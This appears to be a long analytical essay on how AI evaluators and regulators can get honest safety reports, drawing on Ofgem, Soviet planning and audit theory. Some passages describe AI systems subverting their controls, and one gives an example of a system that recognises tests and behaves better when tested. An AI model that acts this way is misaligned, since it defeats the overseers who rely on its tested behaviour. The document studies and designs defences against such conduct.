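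In a smaller comparison that bears directly on who pays, the researchers turned the evaluator into a company that sold extra submissions and early access to new tests. The gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly in both runs with language models, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance alone. The market became more concentrated across 30 rule-based runs, though not clearly enough to rule out chance, and less concentrated in the two runs with language models.

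Even many such runs wouldn't show whether evaluators soften findings to keep clients, which is the question the Gujarat study addressed. The simulated evaluator could sell a developer more attempts, but the researchers didn't add a mechanism for softening findings. The simulation also leaves out the companies' internal capability tests, which determine whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

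### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluators used to see a model mostly in its last weeks before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests that late couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with an employee's access. Amodei pledged in September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

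Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make these arrangements credible. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings, and that AI companies not own them, govern them or have other significant business with them. It also asks developers to embed several organisations and encourage them to say where they disagree.

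Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's evaluators get employee-like access, and Anthropic pays for their work directly. Another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. Unless that business relationship is too small to count as significant, the arrangement does not meet the letter's conditions.

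Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and it would prefer pooled or government money in the long term. It was also talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to pay for their own pilots. CNBC notes that METR had earlier accepted no payment from OpenAI for its Hugging Face report. Anthropic's paid consultants would therefore have access that most unpaid non-profits could request but would not be guaranteed.

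### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator learns a lot from talking to employees, who know which records exist and which questions to ask. In October, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees could talk.

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the week before. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

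Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Wang warned that the remaining staff would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

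OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, the company refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had told the three what the further breach was.

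Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that admits evaluators needs rules about secrets, and it would be less willing to admit them if staff could share anything they liked. But the dismissals can affect what evaluators learn even if OpenAI's account is right. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably tell evaluators less than the rules permit, and the evaluators won't know what they weren't told.

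### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October.

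Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and equipment. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

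That last restriction matters for safety thresholds because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only the results for released models.

Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This partly solves Dye's problem of ambiguous silence. If OpenAI refuses a request for records, readers will at least know which records Transluce didn't see.

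Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which are stricter about information from conversations. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

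Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a looser role. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it charged no fee.

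All of this falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised, and Transluce says so about its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

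The pilots still give outsiders more than they had in the summer. A team of six gets four months, compared with six days on site for the Hugging Face inquiry. The pilots' terms are also published, so readers can judge the final reports against them. But the developer wrote or approved every term, and it can offer the next evaluator worse ones.

### Who would choose, pay and check?

Rules could take some of these decisions away from the developer. The rules that existed or were under discussion in late 2026 deal mostly with who may act as an evaluator, and less with who hires one.

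California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Evaluators commonly sign contracts with the companies they judge. This practice appears to continue, and Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both bills, calls it a possible conflict of interest. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether California should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit.

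The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, also relies on independent verification organisations. Under the framework that Fathom introduced in 2025, the government would license these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Freedman argues in CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

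Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord leaves funding and access unsettled. OpenAI cites it as one reason for its pilots. Mowshowitz sees a possible retreat, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
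|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Technical staff who repeat some measurements |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce, apart from computing and equipment | Readers, using the published terms |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Usually the developer, by contract | Usually the developer | California, through standards and a registry |
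| White House accord | The developer | Left open | Left open |
| Fund proposed by Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Mostly developers, through the fund | Accreditation bodies, in the long run |

A licence or registry can keep out evaluators who are incompetent or have an obvious conflict of interest. It is less effective against a competent evaluator who softens a report to keep a client, because the licensing body sees the same softened report as everyone else. Gujarat's regulator also certified auditors, but many of them reported polluting factories as clean until someone repeated the measurements.

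A legal duty to hire an evaluator may also change what developers want from one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. A developer that invites evaluators voluntarily may want to know what they find, but one that needs a certificate has a reason to pick the licensed evaluator who asks the fewest questions, unless someone else makes the choice.

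## How can limits be revised without punishing honest reports?

The pollution limits in Gujarat stayed the same whatever the auditors found. If the regulator had tightened a factory's limit each time its pollution fell, honest auditing could have made the ratchet effect worse, because a factory that could no longer hide a good result would have had a reason to avoid producing one. Anyone who sets limits and wants honest reports therefore has to restrict how they will use those reports.

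### Fixing the date or the formula

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, sets multi-year caps on what electricity networks may earn. Ofgem's *RIIO-1 Electricity Distribution* covers one that ran for eight years from April 2015. If a company finds a cheaper way of working, it keeps part of the saving until the next review. Laffont and Tirole's ideal regulator promises never to use what it learns. Ofgem's promise is easier to keep because it lasts only until a known date.

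But a fixed review date also gives companies a reason to delay investments. Suppose a £3 million investment would cut a company's costs by £1 million a year, and the company keeps the whole saving until the review. If it invests at the start of an eight-year period, it saves £8 million. If it invests at the start of the seventh year, it saves only £2 million before the review, which is less than the investment costs, so it waits until after the review. Similarly, a safety regulator that reviewed its requirements every three years should expect few developers to reveal a better filter in the third year.

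A published formula can penalise good results too. According to Ofgem's *Guide to the RIIO-ED1 electricity distribution price control* (2017), each company's yearly target for planned power cuts was its own average over three years, with a two-year lag, so the target for 2015–16 came from the three years ending in 2013–14. If a company earns £1 million for one unusually good year, that year later counts towards three targets, and the company loses a third of a million each time. Discounted at 10% a year, those losses total about £754,000, so the company keeps only about a quarter of its reward. It does better from a lasting improvement, which earns the full reward for two years, two thirds in the third year and one third in the fourth.

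For unplanned power cuts, Ofgem set the targets for the whole period in advance. It used data up to 2012–13, compared the companies with one another and with their own past performance, and tightened the targets every year. Beating a target one year did not make the next year's target any harder than already planned. A safety regulator could do the same by requiring filters to stop 95% of attacks next year, 96% the year after and 97% the year after that, whatever any developer achieves. This fails if the regulator sets a bad schedule and then abandons it, because developers won't believe the next one.

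Ofgem also kept chance events from moving the targets. A company could ask it to exclude a severe storm, defined as one that caused more than eight times the usual daily number of faults within 24 hours. Excluding chance events would solve the earlier problem of a regulator cutting a quota after a lucky year, but it would be risky for AI. Although a freak storm is little evidence of how well a company runs its network, a freak AI failure may be what a safety rule is meant to prevent.

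### News about ability and news about danger

A safety regulator could promise not to tighten a requirement just because it learns that a developer could cheaply meet a stricter one. But it shouldn't promise to wait until the next review to act on new evidence that the danger is greater than it thought.

Nothing in Laffont and Tirole's model can turn out to be dangerous, so the model doesn't test this division. It does suggest that a partial promise can help. They cite work by Baron and Besanko on a regulator that can promise only to stay with a firm and treat it fairly. With that promise, firms with different costs can reveal those costs in the first period, which is impossible if the regulator can promise nothing.

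A narrow promise from the regulator could protect the developer with the cheap safeguard. Candour earned that developer 3 million dollars, but a new rule would cost it 4.5 million in present value. Suppose the regulator promises to introduce the rule only after news of greater danger, which has a 20% chance of arriving. If the news arrives, the regulator is certain to impose the rule on a developer known to have a cheap safeguard, and does so half the time otherwise. Candour then raises the chance of the rule from 10% to 20%, which costs the developer 450,000 dollars on average, so it still gains about 2.5 million by being candid.

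The promise is worthless if the regulator can call anything a danger whenever it wants a stricter rule. One safeguard would be to let a separate body decide whether the danger has grown, without telling it which developers could comply cheaply.

A bigger problem is that the same result is often evidence of both a developer's ability and its product's danger. If a filter stops 98% of attacks instead of 95%, the developer has shown more ability, and a regulator can leave the requirement unchanged. If a model solves 61 hacking tasks instead of 38, the developer has become more capable and its product more dangerous, and no sensible regulator would promise to ignore that. Separating evidence of ability from evidence of danger can therefore protect honest reports about safeguards, but it does little to protect honest reports about dangerous capabilities. A developer that discovers a new way around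 its own filter would also still bring a stricter rule on itself by reporting it.

A regulator can keep its requirements stable and still reserve the right to withdraw permission. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani analyse an activity that a regulator can approve and then stop once enough bad news has accumulated. Under such a rule, a developer could lose permission because of harm, but a good result wouldn't raise the standard it had to meet.

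### Targets taken from competitors

In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition, which bases each company's target on the results of similar companies rather than its own. Suppose three developers have filters that stop 99%, 96% and 93% of attacks, and each must match the average of the other two. Their requirements are 94.5%, 96% and 97.5%. If the leader improves to 99.8%, its own requirement stays at 94.5%, while its rivals' requirements rise by 0.4 percentage points. The leader therefore has no reason to hide the improvement and may want to reveal it.

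The European code's "state of the art" duty lacks this protection, because the leading developer's own best method can raise the standard it must meet. A regulator could instead hold each developer to the best method that any other developer uses. The leader could then let its filter drop from 99% to 96%, which is the threshold effect again. That might be acceptable in exchange for getting the better method disclosed, especially if customers also want strong filters.

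The companies must be similar enough to compare. A developer whose customers include security researchers will receive more requests that look dangerous than one that sells a homework helper, so the same filter could score differently at the two companies. Shleifer suggested adjusting for differences that the regulator can observe. But each adjustment gives companies something new to argue about, and none corrects for differences the regulator can't see.

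Many setters base a company's limit on both its own results and its competitors', as Ofgem did for unplanned power cuts. Margaret Meyer and John Vickers showed in 1997 that such comparisons can weaken or strengthen the ratchet effect, depending on what the companies have in common.

Suppose a developer's test score is its true strength plus luck, and the two vary equally. The regulator sets next year's requirement at its best estimate of the developer's strength. If it looks at one developer alone, it attributes half of any surprise to strength, so an extra point this year raises next year's requirement by half a point. A competitor's score changes this in one of two ways:

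| What the two developers share | Rise in next year's requirement for one extra point |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so comparison doesn't help | 1/2 point |
| The same strength, but separate luck | 1/3 point |
| The same luck, but separate strength | 2/3 point |

Developers that rely on the same published technique may be similarly strong. If so, each developer's score is also evidence about the other, and the regulator relies less on each one's own result. But if they took the same unusually easy test, both benefited from the same luck. The regulator can tell from the competitor's score that the test was easy, so it learns more from the difference between their scores. Giving everyone the same test is fairer and more accurate, but it can also give a strong developer more reason to hold back.

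Comparison also tempts companies to collude. Suppose each of the three developers can improve its filter by two points for 1 million dollars a year, and the regulator pays 1 million for every point by which a developer beats the average of the others. A developer that improves alone profits by 1 million. If all three improve, each spends 1 million and earns nothing, so they would all be better off agreeing not to improve. A developer that broke the agreement would gain 1 million in the first year, but lose 1 million a year once its rivals improved too.

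Three laboratories that read one another's safety reports could collude to keep standards low without discussing it. Regulators can't forbid all contact, because developers need to warn one another about new attacks. Even without collusion, all three laboratories might have poor filters. A safety rule that judges each laboratory against its competitors therefore also needs an absolute minimum.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

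In 1971, Soviet planners began letting factory managers choose their own targets, to get them to reveal how much their factories could produce. Weitzman analysed the reform in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), four years before he published his formula for the ratchet effect.

The planners set a base target and three bonus rates, and the manager then declares a target. Each unit declared above the base target adds β to the manager's bonus. Each unit produced beyond the declared target adds a smaller amount, α, and each unit of shortfall subtracts a larger amount, γ. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, γ is 3, the base target is 70, and the factory can produce 90.

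| Declared target | Earned by declaring | Adjustment after production | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 × 10 = 20 | + 1 × 10 | 30 |
| 90 | 2 × 20 = 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 × 30 = 60 | − 3 × 10 | 30 |

A manager earns the most by reporting truthfully. Declaring one unit too few gives up 2 and gets back only 1, while declaring one unit too many gains 2 and then loses 3. Truthful reporting remains the best choice as long as the reward for each unit declared (β, here 2) is greater than the reward for each unit produced above the declaration (α, here 1) and less than the penalty for each unit of shortfall (γ, here 3). Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above it.

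If the manager isn't sure what the factory can produce, the best declaration is a level that it will reach with probability

(γ − β) / (γ − α).

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, the probability of meeting the declared figure is one half, so the manager declares the median forecast. If the planners raise the penalty for a shortfall from 3 to 5, the probability rises to three quarters and the manager declares a more cautious figure. Managers who dislike risk will be more cautious still. A safety regulator could choose how reliable it wants promises to be in the same way, by asking developers to declare what share of attacks their filters would stop and setting a high penalty for falling short.

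The scheme rewards understatement if the base later rises to whatever the manager declared. A manager who honestly declares 90 earns 40 this year and nothing next year, when the base is 90. One who declares 70 but produces 90 earns 20 this year. The base stays at 70, so declaring 90 next year earns this manager another 40, for a total of 60. Each unit of understatement loses the manager 1 this year and gains 2 next year. If the planners set the base from output instead, the manager would have to produce less to hide the factory's capacity, as Nove's director did.

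Weitzman knew about this problem but left it out of his calculations to keep them simple. He thought it would be less acute under the reform because planners were supposed to fix the rates for five years. But he also noted that officials had adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises, which defeats the purpose if they do it systematically. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to study what happens over two periods. Grigoriadis's lecture slides attribute the reform's failure to planners who set a higher target the next time, though slides are weak evidence for such a claim.

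### Ofgem's two attempts

Ofgem later used a similar menu, called the information quality incentive. Each network company forecast its spending, and Ofgem made its own estimate. The lower the company's forecast relative to Ofgem's estimate, the larger the share of any saving it kept. An upfront payment or penalty made an accurate forecast the most profitable choice.

The reward for accuracy was small. In one payment table in Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a company that will spend £110 million against an estimate of £100 million loses £2.38 million if it forecasts correctly and £2.50 million if it forecasts either £100 million or £120 million. In another example, a company that will spend £85 million gives up only £0.3 million by forecasting £105 million. It would probably accept that loss if the higher forecast helped it win a more generous allowance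 in the next period.

More than halfway through the period, Ofgem found that companies in three sectors had systematically forecast higher spending than they now expected. It acknowledged that some of the gap could come from real improvements in efficiency, which from outside look the same as padded forecasts. The companies also had reason to be wary of revealing low costs, because Ofgem could use them to set lower allowances. The consultancy CEPA found in its *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018) that most companies were on course to underspend, and it expected consumers to benefit when Ofgem lowered allowances to reflect those costs. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, Ofgem decided that the incentive had failed to produce accurate estimates and replaced it.

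Ofgem considered larger penalties for inaccuracy, which would have cost the company in the second example £2 million instead of £0.3 million. It also considered a scheme from the water regulator, Ofwat, that rewards ambitious forecasts. A company that spends £110 million against an estimate of £100 million loses £6 million if it forecast £110 million, but only £5 million if it forecast £80 million. The company does better with the low forecast even if it never believed it. An AI regulator that rewarded ambitious safety promises without punishing broken ones would get the same unfounded optimism. Ofgem also raised the ratchet problem by asking the companies whether they would submit demanding forecasts if it might use those forecasts to set their allowances.

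The replacement, the business plan incentive, scores companies' plans on quality as well as cost. The economics consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that in the latest round, rewards and penalties were at most 0.118 percentage points of companies' return on equity, and six of eight companies received rewards. But Ofgem allowed only 85% of the spending the companies requested, so either they were still asking for too much or Ofgem was granting too little.

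For the next electricity distribution price control, Ofgem is relying more on information from outside the companies. Oxera's *Depiction of Ofgem’s RIIO-ED3 SSMD* describes regional demand forecasts that all companies must use, with a separate body checking how they apply them. AI regulators would need outside evidence even more, because Ofgem can at least find out what a company spent. A developer that forecasts a score of 38 on a dangerous-capability test can produce that score by testing for only an afternoon. A menu would then reward the false forecast unless someone else ran a thorough test.

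### Why an approval bar might fall

The limits discussed so far change between one report and the next, but a standard can also change while evidence about a single product is still coming in. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) studies a company that pays for tests and can stop at any time, and a regulator that decides how much evidence to require. The company wants approval more than the regulator does. A regulator that ran its own tests would keep the standard fixed, but one that relies on the company does better to lower it after bad results.

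Suppose a new safeguard is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. Each good test result doubles the odds that it is adequate, and each bad one halves them. A test costs the developer $3 million, and approval is worth $100 million to it. For the public, approving an adequate safeguard is worth $100 million and approving an inadequate one costs $400 million. Approval therefore breaks even for the public at odds of 4 to 1, but the regulator requires 16 to 1.

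The early results are poor, and the odds fall to 1 to 4. If the developer keeps testing until the odds reach either 16 to 1, the threshold for approval, or 1 to 8, it has about a 10.7% chance of approval, worth 10.7 million dollars. The tests would cost 11.4 million on average, so it gives up. If the regulator lowers that threshold to 8 to 1, the chance of approval rises to 11.4% and the expected cost of testing falls to 10.2 million, so the developer continues. The public then gains about 5 million dollars on average instead of nothing.

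In McClellan's solution, the regulator lowers the bar only when the developer is about to quit, and only by enough to prevent that. It never raises the bar back if results improve, and below a certain point it lets the developer quit. Later approvals are therefore more likely to be mistakes. In the example, one approval in 17 is wrong when the odds are 16 to 1 in favor, and one in nine when they are 8 to 1.

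The rule changes if the company knows something about its product before testing begins. McClellan finds that the regulator may then offer a fast track to companies that say they are confident in their product. These companies start with a lower bar, but if their results fall to a set level, the bar jumps up and comes down again only as further bad results arrive. A bluffing company has more reason to fear the jump because its results are more likely to fall that far. If losing the fast track costs a company 10 million dollars, an honest company with a 20% chance of losing it expects to lose 2 million, and a bluffer with a 60% chance expects to lose 6 million. A fast track worth 4 million would therefore attract only the honest company.

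McClellan also shows that the regulator does better with a company that knows the truth about its product than with one that knows no more than the regulator, because a company that knows its product is bad gives up sooner. This is an argument against rules that give companies a reason to stay ignorant. Higher testing costs can also help the regulator, because they deter companies that doubt their own products.

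McClellan's main example is drug approval. When a trial fails, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often lets the company run another to the same standard. The failed trial is still evidence against the drug, so keeping the same standard for the second trial lowers the overall bar for approval. After many Alzheimer's drugs had failed, the FDA also proposed dropping one of its criteria for a successful Alzheimer's trial. These cases fit the theory, although the Alzheimer's proposal concerned a whole class of drugs and the model describes only a single drug.

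The regulator announces McClellan's rule in advance and lowers the bar only to keep useful tests going, unlike the loosening that worries critics of AI companies. But most AI developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model, so they have no reason to stop at a regulator's bar. McClellan's model also assumes that the regulator sees every result, as it might if developers had to register tests in advance. If a developer could run tests privately and publish only the good results, the odds would mean little.

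The right bar also depends on the size of the possible harm. If approving an inadequate safeguard cost 10 billion dollars instead of 400 million, the regulator would break even only at odds of 100 to 1. A bar of 16 to 1 would already be far too low, and lowering it further to keep the developer testing would be reckless. But *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2020) finds that higher standards of evidence can encourage manipulation, because honest experiments are less likely to meet them.

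### When a company revises its own limits

A company that sets its own thresholds can't easily bind itself to them, but it can make loosening them slower and more visible, most simply by requiring a notice period. If Anthropic had needed to give 90 days' notice before narrowing its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the older wording would still have applied when it activated ASL-3 that month. The company would then have had to meet that wording, delay its models or openly break its rule.

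A notice period is less effective against a company that plans ahead. Karnofsky had been pushing to end Anthropic's pause pledge for about a year, so even six months' notice might not have changed the outcome. But it would have given outsiders time to object while the pledge still applied.

Long notice periods can also discourage companies from making strict promises. Suppose a promise would bring a developer a reputational benefit worth $2 million, but there is a 30% chance that it will turn out to be pointless and cost $10 million a year until the developer can drop it. The developer won't make the promise if the notice period is one year, because the expected cost is $3 million, but will if it is three months, which lowers the expected cost to $750,000. It makes sense to let companies tighten their rules immediately and require notice only for loosening them, with a notice period no longer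 than outsiders need to examine the change.

Published reasons help most if the company has said beforehand what would justify a change. For example, it might say that it will relax a security requirement only if an outside team fails to steal a model in three attempts. Readers can then check the company's later explanation against that condition. If the company writes its explanation only after it wants the change, it can choose whichever true reason sounds best.

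Requiring outside approval takes the decision to revise a limit away from the people who would profit from it. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements after a competitor's risky release, but OpenAI judges whether it has met the conditions for doing so. An outside approver could make that judgement, although it would still depend on OpenAI for much of the evidence. The rules would also have to specify what happens if the approver doesn't answer in time. If silence counts as consent, the company has a reason to send a long and confusing request just before the deadline. If it counts as refusal, the approver can block a sensible change by doing nothing.

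A right of appeal would bring in people whom the company didn't choose. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* describes the first appeal by a network user against an Ofgem price control, which British Gas brought before the Competition and Markets Authority. The authority rejected four of British Gas's five grounds but partly upheld its objection to how Ofgem had adjusted the upfront rewards and penalties in the information quality incentive. That reduced what the networks could recover by about £105 million, or less than 0.4%. British Gas had a clear financial reason to appeal because it buys services from the networks. A weaker limit on help with biological weapons could harm almost anyone, but few of those people would have the money or the test results needed to contest it.

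## What makes it costly to misreport or to stay silent?

A regulator that promises not to tighten a limit after good results removes one reason to hide them, but a developer can still profit from hiding bad results. A developer that cares only about money will hide bad results unless the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain.

The European Commission can fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to 3% of that turnover, which is €600 million. If hiding a test result would earn the developer €60 million, the Commission needs at least a 10% chance of catching the developer to deter it. If hiding the result would earn €1 billion, perhaps by avoiding a delay to a major release, the fine alone can't deter the developer even if detection is certain. If the developer expects a fine of only €100 million instead of the maximum, the Commission needs a 60% chance of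 catching it to deter it from hiding a result for a €60 million gain.

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer would lose the whole €1 billion as well as paying €600 million, hiding the result stops being profitable once the chance of detection passes 62.5%.

### Auditing past offenders more often

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator inspects known violators more often than other firms, so a violation brings closer scrutiny as well as any fine.

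Suppose 100 firms could each save €10 million a year by misreporting, the fine is €30 million, and the regulator can carry out 20 audits a year. If it picks firms at random, each firm that misreports expects to pay €6 million a year in fines, so they all misreport. Now suppose the regulator keeps a watch list and audits 40% of the firms on it each year, but only 10% of the others. Any firm it catches goes on the list, and half of the listed firms that pass an audit come off it. A listed firm would expect to pay €12 million a year for misreporting, so it reports honestly. The others still misreport, but about a third of the firms are on the list at any time, so the same 20 audits get honest reports from about a third of the firms instead of none.

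There are too few leading AI developers for these proportions to carry over, but a regulator could treat a single company's reports the same way. If it caught a developer leaving out failed runs, it could inspect all of that developer's test logs for the next three years. The example also assumes that an audit always exposes a false report, which is optimistic for AI.

### A smaller penalty for owning up

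Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can get offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. A developer with a 10% chance of a €600 million fine expects to pay €60 million. If the regulator charges €59 million to anyone who confesses, confessing is slightly cheaper than staying silent. A developer deciding whether to misreport still expects to lose about as much as before, but the regulator no longer has to investigate those who confess.

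The discount for confessing must not be too generous. If confessing removed the whole penalty, a developer could misreport and then confess once detection began to look likely.

But a fine is rarely the only cost of confessing. Suppose confessing would also lead to lawsuits costing €100 million, while staying silent carries a 10% chance of losing €700 million, an expected loss of €70 million. The developer will then stay silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. Such lawsuits are plausible in the United States. Kierans and colleagues point out that courts there judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. In a 1932 case, operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, even though it was common practice. A developer that admits it ignored a voluntary AI safety standard may therefore be giving evidence to the people who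 sue it.

American aviation encourages people to report their own mistakes by having an agency other than the regulator collect the reports. Pilots and other aviation workers can send them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally can't use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a mistake in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no violations in the previous five years.

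If a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 and the FAA has a 10% chance of discovering the mistake, filing a report that prevents the suspension is worth $2,000 to the pilot. AI developers could use a similar system for honest mistakes, but it would be a poor fit for deliberate concealment. Reports would also be harder to keep anonymous, because there are so few leading developers that a description of an incident could identify the company.

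Developers could also get something in return for reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute reports would receive other developers' information about risks and safeguards. The reports would cover near misses as well as actual harm, and commercially sensitive details would go only to governments.

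Suppose each of five developers has information worth $3 million to each of the others, and preparing a report costs $5 million. If anyone can read the reports, a developer that stays silent while the others report gains $12 million, whereas one that reports gains only $7 million after paying for its report. Kolt and colleagues propose giving access only to developers that report. A silent developer would then gain nothing, so it would do better to report. But a developer could get access by submitting something trivial, so somebody would have to judge the quality of the reports.

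### Tests that nobody can prepare for

A regulator can also make misreporting riskier by keeping developers uncertain about what it will check. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses secret measures, combinations of measures, random selection, and measures the assessor chooses only after the work is finished.

Suppose a developer has weaknesses in ten areas, each of which costs €1 million to fix, and the regulator can test only one area. If the regulator announces the area in advance, the developer fixes only that one. If it picks the area at random after the developer has finished, each weakness has a 10% chance of being found. With a penalty of €15 million, leaving a weakness in place then costs €1.5 million on average, so the developer fixes all ten. With a penalty of €8 million, the average cost is only €0.8 million, so the developer fixes none. A random test therefore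 needs a larger penalty than an announced one, because each weakness is less likely to be found.

Drawing areas at random can also be unfair. If two developers have each fixed nine areas and the regulator draws a separate area for each, one may pay €15 million while the other pays nothing. Manheim warns that randomness can look unfair and can weaken motivation, because people find it harder to see how their efforts affect the result.

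Secrecy has similar drawbacks and also becomes less effective over time, since people can work out from past results what the assessor rewards. An assessor may also leak the measure, especially if its own reputation depends on good results. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when assessors use them once and then replace them, as schools do with exam questions. But changing the questions can introduce new errors, as the simulated market with secret tests showed.

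If the assessor chooses the measure afterwards, it can discard any measure that people have gamed but can also favour its friends. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the choice open, such as the weight of each measure, and letting someone with no direct involvement decide. Combining several measures makes gaming harder, but the extra complexity can also make any gaming harder for the designer to notice.

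Developers need to know what standard a model must meet before they spend money on it. A regulator could publish the standard and the list of ten areas, and hold back only the result of the draw.

### Checking claims against sealed outcomes

An unannounced test won't help if the AI system can tell it apart from ordinary use and behaves better during it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) proposes auditing ordinary use instead. Before a system starts work, an auditor selects a random sample of its future tasks and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the selection secret and prevents the auditor from changing it later. Once the system has done the work, an independent judge decides which of the selected tasks it failed, and the auditor reveals the selection.

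In one of deVadoss's examples, the limit is a failure rate of 5%, and a system passes an audit if it fails at most 11 of 400 tasks. One system has a true failure rate of 6%, but it recognises every test and fails 60% less often when tested. It passes an ordinary audit about 74% of the time and a sealed one 0.2% of the time.

The sealed results can also show whether an outside evaluator told the truth. Suppose the evaluator certified a failure rate of 2% when the true rate was 6%. deVadoss would use a scoring rule that makes the expected penalty grow with the square of the error. At $125,000 times the square of the error in percentage points, the evaluator would expect to lose $2 million, enough to offset the $2 million that an honest report cost it in the earlier example. But understating the rate by one point would cost it only $125,000, so an evaluator that could earn $200,000 by doing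 so would still understate the rate.

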